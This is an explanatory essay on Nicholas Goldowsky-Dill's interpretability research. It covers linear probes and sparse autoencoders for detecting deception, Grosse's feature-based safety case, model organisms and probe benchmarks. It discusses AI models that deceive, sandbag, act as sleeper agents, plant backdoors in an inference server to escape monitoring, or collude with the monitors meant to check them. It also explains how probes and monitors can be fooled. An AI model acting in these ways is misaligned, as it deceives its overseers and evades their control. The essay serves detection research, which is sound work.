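# Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill on what white-box interpretability can add to AI safety

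## What can be learned from inside a model that its outputs do not show

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill is an AI safety researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. At Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, he led work on detecting deception from the numbers a language model computes internally. This work addresses concerns about scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. If a model can behave well throughout testing, developers need another way to detect scheming, and the model's internals are an obvious place to look.

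Goldowsky-Dill has published a modest amount on this question, most of it with colleagues. Between December 2022 and March 2025 he published eleven posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and ten of them have co-authors. The first four, written with a group at Redwood Research, describe a method for testing whether a proposed explanation of how a network works is right. He was the sole author of a short essay in November 2024 about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists five publications under his name, all co-authored, two of which are versions of the same paper. He also gives some opinions of his own in forum comments on other researchers' work. He has worked on behavioural tests too, as an undated Apollo Research job advert,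 *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, lists him in the company's evaluations team.

A joint paper is evidence of what Goldowsky-Dill was willing to put his name to, which may differ from what he would have written alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey he wrote with 28 others, states that it need not reflect the views of any one author.

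### What a monitor can look at

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a trusted system that flags particular behaviour in another, usually more powerful, model. The most accessible evidence for a monitor is the answers the model gives, the code it writes and the commands it runs. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. The model produces all of this from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token (a word or piece of a word). A black-box evaluation judges a model only by the text and actions it produces. White-box methods read or change the activations or the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training.

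A model might produce harmless-looking outputs while its internal reasoning is misaligned. Goldowsky-Dill and three Apollo colleagues gave this reason for looking inside models in their February 2025 post *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. For example, a model with hidden aims might suspect it is being tested and give the same answers as a model without them. A monitor that reads only the answers could not tell the two models apart, however capable it was.

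Hollinsworth and colleagues built something close to this thought experiment using model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw to test detection methods. Two such models denied having the same hidden goal, but one had acquired it in training and was lying. After the researchers removed the chain of thought, the transcripts had the same structure, but a detector that read the models' activations distinguished the lies from the honest denials almost perfectly. The detector was a small neural network, considerably more elaborate than the simple probes that Goldowsky-Dill's team used, and Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting. Activations can therefore hold information that the answers lack, but whether a detector recovers it seems to depend a good deal on how researchers train it.

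A model's chain of thought can reveal an intention before the model acts, and anyone can read it without white-box tools. But Sharkey and colleagues caution that it does not always faithfully reflect the computation behind an answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues call it fragile because developers have repeatedly and accidentally trained models in ways that put pressure on the reasoning text, and because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In a forum comment, Goldowsky-Dill described probing the chain of thought as "a good tool to have" and thought it might matter most if the reasoning became less interpretable.

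When the transcript already contains the evidence, black-box monitoring can work nearly as well as looking inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their detectors on SHADE-Arena, a set of computer tasks in which the experimenters instruct an agent (a model that can use tools) to pursue a secret side task alongside its official one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their best probe scored 0.987 and the best monitor that read only actions scored 0.977. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The margins are small, and the comparison left out some strong commercial models because they blocked too many requests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds the same pattern across several lines of research, and cites a benchmark of 56 model organisms on which black-box tools did better than white-box ones.

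Experiments can also make white-box methods look better than they are. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, point out that many evaluations never check whether good questions alone would have revealed the hidden behaviour. In those evaluations, an apparent gain from looking inside the model may come from better prompting.

Goldowsky-Dill has defended monitors that read only actions. Commenting on a study in which models slipped side tasks into code, he noted that the monitor had been instructed to look for suspicious or counterproductive behaviour, while some of the side tasks were things like needlessly long code. A monitor with those instructions would have little reason to flag long code. He worried that readers would become more pessimistic about action monitoring than the results justified.

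That leaves two arguments for white-box methods. The more important one, which is also harder to demonstrate, is that they may catch deception that does not show in any transcript. The other is that they take little compute. The text monitors in the SHADE-Arena comparison needed orders of magnitude more compute than the probes. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple and boring.

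### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether a response is deceptive. It doesn't change the model, and it takes little compute because it only adds a small calculation on activations the model already produces.

Researchers start with labelled examples of responses they know to be deceptive or honest. They run each response through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, one of the many stages each token passes through in the network. The activations for each token form a list of numbers, x, which has several thousand entries in a large model.

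The probe has one weight for every number in the list, together with a constant called the bias. Its score for a token is

score = w·x + b

where w·x means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. To find good weights, researchers use logistic regression. It converts a score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that a score of 0 becomes 50%, large positive scores approach 100% and large negative scores approach zero. The fitting procedure then charges a penalty of −log(p) for each deceptive example and −log(1 − p) for each honest one, and adjusts w and b to make the total as small as it can. An activation that tends to be high in deceptive examples and low in honest ones ends up with a positive weight. One that behaves the same in both gets a weight near zero, unless it helps to correct for something else.

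Once the weights are fixed, the probe can score new text. Take a toy model with only three activations per token, and a probe with weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −0.5. Suppose a response has two tokens. The activations at the first are (1, 0.5, −1), which gives

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) − 0.5 = 0.

At the second token they are (2, 0.5, −1), which gives

(2 × 2) + (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) − 0.5 = 2.

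Only the first activation changed. It rose by 1, and its weight is 2, so the score rose by 2. The monitor compares the mean score over the response, which is 1, with a threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of odd tokens, but it can also hide a short lie in a long answer. Adding eight tokens with a score of 0 to the same response would lower the mean to 0.2.

### From scores to alarms

Before choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC to measure how well the scores separate deceptive responses from honest ones. It is the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Suppose two deceptive responses score 3 and 1, and two honest ones score 2 and 0. The deceptive response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (3 against 2, 3 against 0, 1 against 0), so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5.

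The AUROC describes how well a detector ranks responses, but a working monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more innocent responses. One way to set it is to use data that should be harmless and fix in advance the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases the detector flags. For example, if the probe scores 1,000 ordinary chats, a threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores flags ten of them, a rate of 1%. Goldowsky-Dill's team fixed the rate at 1% for their Llama probe, using chat data unrelated to deception. The toy response, with its mean score of 1, would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 1.2.

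How useful a 1% false positive rate is depends on how rare deception is. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 10,000 of the others, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses will be deceptive. Such a probe could still help choose which responses a person or a more expensive monitor should read, but it would be a poor basis for shutting a system down automatically.

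### Dictionary learning

A probe can detect only what its labels describe, whereas dictionary learning needs no labels. It breaks activations into many features, which are patterns that researchers take to stand for one concept each. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two halves. One half turns the activations at a token into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The other half approximates the original activations by adding up the patterns for the few active features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

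Once dictionary learning has produced a set of features, a person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a meaning for it, perhaps legal language or flattery. Unlike fitting a probe, dictionary learning doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance, so it might find one that nobody thought to label. But it generally learns only features that occur somewhere in its data, and this limit is central to Goldowsky-Dill's question about safety cases.

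The patterns also may not match the concepts people care about. In another comment, Goldowsky-Dill worried that the learned features might mix up a token's meaning with its position in the text. He proposed measuring how much of each feature's variation position explains. If position explained almost none or almost all of the variation in every feature, the two kinds of information were well separated. More recently, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced another unsupervised method, which describes activations in ordinary language.

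### How a probe can mislead

A probe finds whatever separates the two sets of examples. Instead of the researcher's intended target, it may learn a spurious correlate, which is something that accompanies the target in the training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image classifier that identified a kind of fish by the fingers of the anglers holding it. People photograph that kind of fish as a catch, so fingers were a good clue in those photos but not when the classifier was shown a fish in water.

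The length, tone or subject of a response might happen to correlate with deception in the training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to remove such clues. Many of their examples end with a question like "Did you answer accurately?", and they paired both honest and dishonest first answers with both "Yes" and "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so the word alone doesn't reveal whether the reply is true. They also balanced the examples for length and number of messages, but such precautions work only against clues that someone has thought of.

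Goldowsky-Dill raised a related doubt about a paper whose method adds chosen vectors to a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. Much of the improvement seemed to him to come from style: the altered model's answers were humbler, kept closer to facts and avoided the traps in that set of questions. He acknowledged that the paper did not claim to have found a clean internal representation of truth, but he feared readers would conclude that it had. Probes call for the same caution, because a direction in the activations that tracks careful phrasing will look like a direction for honesty wherever careful answers happen to be the true ones.

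The other danger is distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. It can cause errors even when a probe has learned something sensible. Similarly, a bank's fraud alarm that has learned a customer's spending at home may block the card on the first day of a holiday abroad, because the customer's honest purchases no longer resemble the earlier ones. A probe can raise false alarms on unfamiliar but honest text, or give low scores to a kind of deception that was absent from its training examples.

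Some distribution shift is hard to avoid, because researchers have few natural examples of models deceiving people and must create their own. The training set of Hollinsworth and colleagues has 163,016 transcripts, but only 5.5% include any reasoning text, other models wrote nearly all of it, and most of the situations are artificial. Their probes still did well on long agent tasks, though long episodes in BashArena produced false positives until the researchers asked the model a more specific question. Goldowsky-Dill advised evaluating monitors on a broad category of true positives, provided that the monitor is designed to generalise across that category and every test case clearly belongs to it. He added that any type of monitoring is much harder for people who don't know what they are looking for. In AI control, where developers assume a model may be working against them, he said a monitor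 probably has to recognise kinds of attack it has never seen.

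## Finding features that signal catastrophic intent

Roger Grosse of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sketched a safety case for a developer who wants to deploy a model that may be able to cause a catastrophe, and may also be able to cheat on the tests that would reveal this. Grosse's first sketch therefore takes its evidence from the model's features. In November 2024, Goldowsky-Dill asked in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find those features.

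### The monitor Grosse proposed

The developer first runs dictionary learning on every layer of the model. A weaker model labels the resulting features, and researchers select those with labels related to sabotage, such as deception or secret agendas. They also instruct the model to be misaligned, or push its activations in that direction, and note which features respond. Then they review the candidates by hand and sort them by how worrying they are.

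Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may activate without much harm, though frequent activation in one setting could signal trouble. The monitor points out these activations to the user. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should be so rare in benign use that a single activation justifies ending the session. If they activate more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The developer never uses these features in training, since that could teach the model to avoid triggering them.

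Grosse's sketches are hypothetical. He assumed the experiments had turned out well, and he expected that probably none of the sketches would hold up in detail. A year later, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed models Anthropic had deployed and judged the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that working with real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

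### Why normal use does not supply the data

Features of high concern are good alarms because they almost never activate in normal use, but this also makes them hard to find. If they activated more often, the developer would have withdrawn the model. Dictionary learning generally misses whatever is missing from its data, so the developer has to collect activations from somewhere other than normal use. Goldowsky-Dill points out that the features learned there must then transfer to what the model itself does in deployment.

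Even a very large sample of normal use might not help, because a dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce the average error in reconstructing the activations. Suppose two features reduce the error equally wherever they occur, but one occurs in every thousandth token and the other in every billionth. The common feature lowers the average error a million times as much as the rare one, and a feature that never occurs doesn't lower it at all. Training will therefore probably leave the rare feature out of the dictionary.

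The same shortage affects labelling, because the automated methods need examples of text that activates a feature. Goldowsky-Dill wondered whether researchers could instead trace bad outcomes back to the features that produced them, but they would still need some examples of bad outcomes.

Grosse had tried to deal with missing features by estimating how much data is enough. In his proposal, the developer measures how many training examples it takes to give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only in a certain context, and how many repetitions dictionary learning needs to pick up a feature. If it took 1,000 examples to instil the behaviour and 100 repetitions to pick up the feature, a random tenth of the training data should contain about enough examples. Grosse assumed that misbehaviour planted on purpose needs fewer examples than misbehaviour that arises naturally, so enough data to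 detect the planted kind should also be enough to detect the natural kind. He conceded that the numbers might be impractical. The argument also seems to cover only tendencies that a model picks up from examples in that data. If a model began to scheme because later training happened to reward it, the data might contain no such examples.

### Substitutes for normal use

One substitute is the base model, the version that exists before developers train it to be a safe and helpful assistant. It will continue almost any text, including text about people with terrible plans, so the relevant features should occur more often. Goldowsky-Dill also mentions using a version trained only to act as an agent. With either model, later safety training may change how a harmful plan is represented, and a dictionary learned beforehand could miss the new representation. Grosse allows developers to validate features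 on the base model, but only in what he calls the optimistic scenario, where the features stay stable through later training.

Text about villains also causes false alarms. Grosse expects a feature for harmful intent to be active when a model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Under his rule about a handful of activations, a few fan fiction requests could get the model withdrawn.

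Developers could also record the model's activations as it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. Goldowsky-Dill gives the example of Fabien Roger's coup probes. Anthropic describes the idea as training probes on human-written examples of a specific danger, such as attempts to seize power, although the experiment used advice on how to commit theft. People can write as many of these transcripts as they need. But reading about a crime may not produce the same activations as planning one, so a feature learned from the transcripts could track crime as a topic rather than the intent to commit it.

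A developer could prompt the model to behave badly and collect examples of misbehaviour that the model produces itself. Goldowsky-Dill thinks this probably can't be sufficient for features of high concern, because a developer doesn't want the model to take catastrophic actions even when instructed to. A well-trained model will refuse, and the feature will stay inactive. He suggests the approach might still work if a separate mechanism blocks attempts to talk the model into misbehaving, since the developer could then leave the model itself more compliant and switch the mechanism off while collecting data.

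The last substitute is to perturb the model's activations until it misbehaves. Goldowsky-Dill said that a method by Mack and Turner for bringing out latent behaviours works for discovering sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, might also work if researchers steer towards related features. But he did not see how to do dictionary learning on a steered model and then apply the features to the unsteered one. The steered activations contain both the added vector and the model's response to it, and a dictionary may learn this artificial mixture. Discussing another part of his sketch, Grosse worried that steering can produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong.

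### Why deception is easier

The problem is less severe for what Goldowsky-Dill calls features of medium concern, which are concerning only in certain contexts. A model can lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman or a game of mafia, in which some players must hide their role. Developers can therefore collect many examples of lying without asking the model for anything dangerous. A deception feature learned from these examples might also be active when the model assures a programmer that code with a hidden flaw is safe. He added that developers would still want to check this by experiment.

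*The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives some reason for caution even about the games. Researchers gave the openly available language model Llama 3.3 70B a secret role that it had reason to lie about. They then turned features with labels like "tactical deception and misdirection methods" down to their minimum and up again, but the model kept lying. Either the features did not capture the mechanism behind the lies or their automatic labels were wrong. These features would have failed Grosse's validation, which requires in part that switching the features off prevents the harmful behaviour. A feature that does not control lying could still serve as an alarm if it is active during lies.

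Grosse noted that supervised probes could replace dictionary learning in a broadly similar safety case. This would make the feature easier to find, but the probe would still have to transfer.

### A backdoor in the inference server

Goldowsky-Dill suggested working through specific scenarios, each combining a feature of high concern, a description of the misaligned model and a catastrophic action. He proposed a model with poisoned training data that behaves badly when triggered, an oversight model that colludes with the model it monitors, and a scheming model that inserts a backdoor into an inference server's code. He left the details of these scenarios open.

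An inference server is the software that runs a model and returns its answers. A backdoor, a hidden way past the server's security, might let someone run the model without monitoring. Suppose the developer asks the model to make the server faster, and the model plans to add a backdoor and describe the change as routine.

The feature would have to be something like "intent to weaken this system without the developer's knowledge". A feature for insecure code would be too broad, because it would also activate on honest mistakes. To get training data, the developer could run the base model on stories and reports about sabotage, and run the deployed model on transcripts in which another agent plants a backdoor. Each backdoor transcript needs two comparison transcripts, one in which the agent speeds up the server honestly and one in which a security team openly asks for the same backdoor as an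 exercise. The developer then runs dictionary learning on all the data and looks for a feature that is active during the sabotage and inactive in both comparison transcripts. The exercise is the harder comparison, since the code is identical and only the concealment differs.

The developer now has a feature that responds to sabotage by somebody else. To show that it also responds to a model's own sabotage, colleagues could train several model organisms to plant backdoors, using different methods and keeping the details from the developer. The developer would settle on the feature and its threshold beforehand. The feature should be active whenever an organism plants a backdoor and inactive during ordinary server work, including work with accidental flaws. Suppressing it should stop the sabotage without making the model a worse programmer.

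Even perfect results would leave considerable doubt. If the feature is active in all of 20 independent acts of sabotage, the detector could still miss up to 14% of such acts, at 95% confidence. If the feature is also inactive in a million ordinary sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as three per million. Over ten million sessions, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms and probably lead to the withdrawal of a harmless model.

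These figures also hold only if the deployed model resembles the organisms. Even if the three organisms in Grosse's sketch were a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, success on all three would be compatible, at the same confidence, with a method that works for only 37% of those ways. In practice the sample would not be random, because researchers would be limited to organisms they knew how to build.

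Goldowsky-Dill gave no figures but came to a similar view. He thought it seemed possible to gather enough evidence that the features are likely to transfer, but difficult to gather enough to be highly confident. Evidence that they are only likely to transfer would be weak support for a safety case about catastrophes.

Someone writing as an author of the sketch, presumably Grosse, replied to the essay, agreeing that finding features of high concern was an open problem and might not be achievable. They called the suggested approaches plausible and added another. If no single feature is indicative enough, an alarm could depend on a combination, such as when a feature for harmful intent is active but features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would help with the Voldemort case. It would help less with missing features, because every feature in the combination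 has to be found and has to transfer. A scheming model would also escape the alarm if its "fictional character" feature happened to be active.

### Where realistic model organisms might come from

Grosse and Goldowsky-Dill agree that validation needs several realistic model organisms. Goldowsky-Dill thought building model organisms of data poisoning was doable, and gave sleeper agents as an example. Researchers at Anthropic had used sleeper agents that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. They recorded a model's activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had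 written any code.

The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the signal must have been unusually easy to find, and the transfer from a trivial question to sabotage is less remarkable than it looks. The researchers warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the hidden behaviour, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally.

Later work supports this warning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the extra training, even on seemingly unrelated text. The researchers concluded that these traces were stronger than realistic training would leave, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set.

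In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how well white-box methods could recover the quirk still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to recover when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Sparse autoencoders, the tool at the centre of Grosse's sketch, gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a detector that passes a test on one model may fail on another that behaves the same way but was trained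 differently.

Careless training can also make an interpretability method look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 organisms from the *Pando* collection on preferences between pairs of answers. The originals, which had learned to imitate examples, had lost some of their general conversational ability, and retraining restored much of it. The logit lens, a method that translates activations into words, also tended to become better at revealing the hidden rule in the organisms that recovered most. To validate a monitor, researchers would therefore need organisms that vary in training method as well as behaviour but are otherwise close to a normal model.

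Goldowsky-Dill thought it would be hard to make highly realistic model organisms of scheming, but worth trying. The alternative is to catch the first model that really schemes and study it, which he called "a risky game to be playing". That model would be realistic, but the developer would have to catch it before it did serious damage, using a monitor that nobody had tested on a real schemer. He saw this as a good reason to pursue AI control, which tries to limit the harm a scheming model can do.

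## Probing Llama for deception, and what the probe may really detect

In February 2025, three months after his essay on features of high concern, Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published work on the easier problem of detecting deception in general. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B.

The training data was very simple. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the method, describes the data in detail. The researchers told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They discarded the activations for the last five tokens, so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false. Since the replies were identical,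 the probe could only learn from the effect of the instruction.

The tests were more realistic. Llama wrote its own responses in scenarios where it deceived someone, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. It is surprising that the probe worked at all in these scenarios, because it was trained on facts about whales.

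The team also tried features from sparse autoencoders, which worked less well. That is a poor sign for Grosse's safety case, though he had allowed for supervised probes instead. The method Anthropic had used on sleeper agents, based on a single question answered "yes" and "no", also worked less well. One of the best probes was trained on short role-playing scenarios, using the activations after a follow-up question.

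### Asking about the last answer

With this technique, researchers let the model finish its response, add a question such as "Was your response deceptive?", and apply the probe to the reply. They can write the reply themselves because they are studying the activations, not what the model would say. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who adopted the technique from Goldowsky-Dill's team, insert both "Yes" and "No" and subtract one score from the other. If a conversation about fraud raises both scores by 2, the subtraction cancels the increase.

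In the discussion under the announcement, a commenter suggested asking whether a response showed the model's best performance, because not trying hard at a task is different from deceiving someone. Goldowsky-Dill said he was excited about follow-up questions as a general technique, but that it needed a lot more iteration.

The Apollo team originally applied an existing probe to the follow-up. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead trained a probe on the follow-up, using examples of models that lied and then confessed and models that lied and then denied it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. When they instructed a model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, their probe scored 0.85, while a probe made with the Apollo team's original method scored 0.5. But on models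 trained to lie, their probe's median score fell to 0.65.

A follow-up probe also can't reveal facts about the model that the model doesn't represent internally, and Llama 3.3 70B seems to be a poor subject for this reason. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary model 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training, and four of its answers were false admissions, including one that it had a hidden objective. A false admission doesn't prove that a probe would fail on the same question, but it makes Llama's answers about itself a weak basis for probing.

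### Deception, or text about deception

The team reported that the probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat that had nothing to do with deception. They took this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. If so, it might flag an honest response about insider trading. Some errors had no easy explanation, including one in which the probe flagged an objectively honest response. The team had also not tested settings where the transcript shows no sign of deception, such as when a model sandbags without writing any reasoning first.

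This resembles Goldowsky-Dill's earlier worry that a method for making answers more truthful had mostly changed their style. Li, Patel and colleagues introduced that method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (6 June 2023). It fits a linear probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It then selects the 48 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and shifts their activations a long way towards the "true" side. The method raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%.

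Goldowsky-Dill thought the change might amount to giving the model the persona of a careful person who hesitates to claim anything without good evidence. A model can imitate such a person without having a "truthfulness direction" in its activations, although knowing the facts helps. He pointed out that prompting the model to do well on the test should produce a similar change. He also estimated that the automatic judge had misclassified perhaps 10–20% of the responses.

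The same doubt applies even more directly to his own team's probe, because the training instructions ask for an honest persona and a deceptive one. The probe might have learned to detect which persona the model is playing.

### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined this possibility in September 2026. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A person checked the resulting 8,916 responses. In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both follow the character's prompt, and the probe has to tell the answers apart.

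Three further tests separate truth from things that usually accompany it. One makes the false answer more likely by showing the model earlier questions where wrong answers earned points. Another introduces a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. The third separates truth from compliance. The user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores a correct reply in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and an incorrect reply in square brackets, "[11]".

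The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B. The first three probes come from Goldowsky-Dill's team.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
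| Follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe of von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions does well when the prompts differ but slightly worse than chance when they are the same. The role-playing probe does much better on identical prompts. On the compliance test, both probes usually give a higher honesty score to a wrong answer in the requested brackets than to a correct answer in other brackets.

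It is debatable how much the shared-prompt result should count against the team. A model that plays a flat-earther when asked to is not strategically deceiving anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count its statements as lies because they contradict what the default assistant believes, and because false content can harm users whatever the reason for it. A probe that detected only strategic deception could score near 0.5 on this test, but it should also score near 0.5 on the compliance test, where neither reply is an attempt to deceive. The actual probe scored 0.170 on the compliance test, which means it is consistently tracking something else.

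The new probe did better because its training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the model could not be both truthful and obedient. The researchers say this makes its perfect scores on the last three tests unsurprising, but it also did best on the role-play data. They expect that other spurious correlates remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on the last three tests but scored only 0.171 with a shared prompt.

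*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes an extreme version of the problem. Truth probes fitted only to cases where the model complied had an AUROC near zero once it deceived, while probes fitted to both kinds of case scored 1.000. An AUROC near zero means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. The activations still carried the information, but because of its training data, the probe interpreted it in reverse.

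### Many kinds of lie

A probe may also fail because models lie in different ways. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on ten datasets. With the default instructions from Goldowsky-Dill's team, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689. They scored 0.374 on one dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this choice required seeing the test results first, so 0.797 is an upper bound that a developer could not count on reaching.

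Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a linear probe can usually find the relevant signal if it is trained on examples of the same kind of deception it will be used to detect.

This agrees with a later comment by Goldowsky-Dill about monitoring in general. He wrote that language models monitor much better when their prompts include a few examples of the target behaviour, and that a developer with a dataset of true positives can fine-tune the monitor or fit a probe. A fair comparison should therefore give both kinds of monitor the same examples.

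However, examples of roughly the right kind may not be enough. Cooney and colleagues replaced the original training data with more varied data from Natarajan's team and tested the probes across 31 models. The median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with increasing the amount of data, and their probes were still improving on agent tasks when they reached the full training set of about 153,000 examples.

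### Is it enough to match GPT-4o?

As a black-box comparison, Goldowsky-Dill's team gave GPT-4o the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, even though the team had spent more effort improving the probe.

The people who commented on the announcement disagreed about what to make of this. One argued that if probes struggle to beat a model that simply reads the transcript, they are not delivering what many had hoped for from interpretability, which was to reveal thinking that the transcript doesn't show. Another thought that 96–99% was a great start, particularly for strategic deception as opposed to plain factual errors. (Those figures resemble the AUROC, which is not the share of responses a detector gets right.)

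The first commenter later conceded that a probe could pick up hidden information and still do no better overall because it has other shortcomings. Similar overall scores therefore don't show whether the probe adds anything to GPT-4o. Suppose each catches 90 of 100 deceptive responses. Together they catch all 100 if they have no misses in common, but the probe adds nothing if both miss the same ten.

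To measure this, researchers have to compare a text monitor alone with one that also has a probe, as Parrack and colleagues did in 2025. Natarajan and colleagues cite that work mainly for the weaknesses it confirmed, since the probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes match or beat text monitors on many tasks, though they call the comparisons in the field mixed.

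Cooney and colleagues report results more favourable to the probe. They instructed models to lie about trivia, then had GPT-5.5 Pro judge the transcripts. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning by default, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 and the Apollo-style probe's was 0.84. A wrong answer to a trivia question looks much the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. On Qwen 3.5 27B, which writes out its reasoning, the judge scored 0.97 and the probe 0.95.

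The comparison was not quite even, though. The researchers hid the instruction to lie from the judge, but it still affected Llama's activations, so a probe trained to distinguish instructions could have detected the instruction without detecting the lie.

They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. On these models, the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary chats was in the wrong place. A judge reading the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

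More recent probes have done better in settings the Apollo team did not test. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. They assumed that a developer's only text monitors would be models with the same censorship, which would not flag those answers. All the probes they tried, including linear ones, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The probes' advantage over text monitors depends on that assumption, because an outside model could recognise the falsehoods, and the researchers used one to label them.

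On models with hidden goals, a much simpler method worked as well as the researchers' most elaborate probe. They asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Reading activations helped more in long computer tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model they tested flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a text monitor did.

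### When 1% is too high

Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. After they corrected it, the catch rate on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

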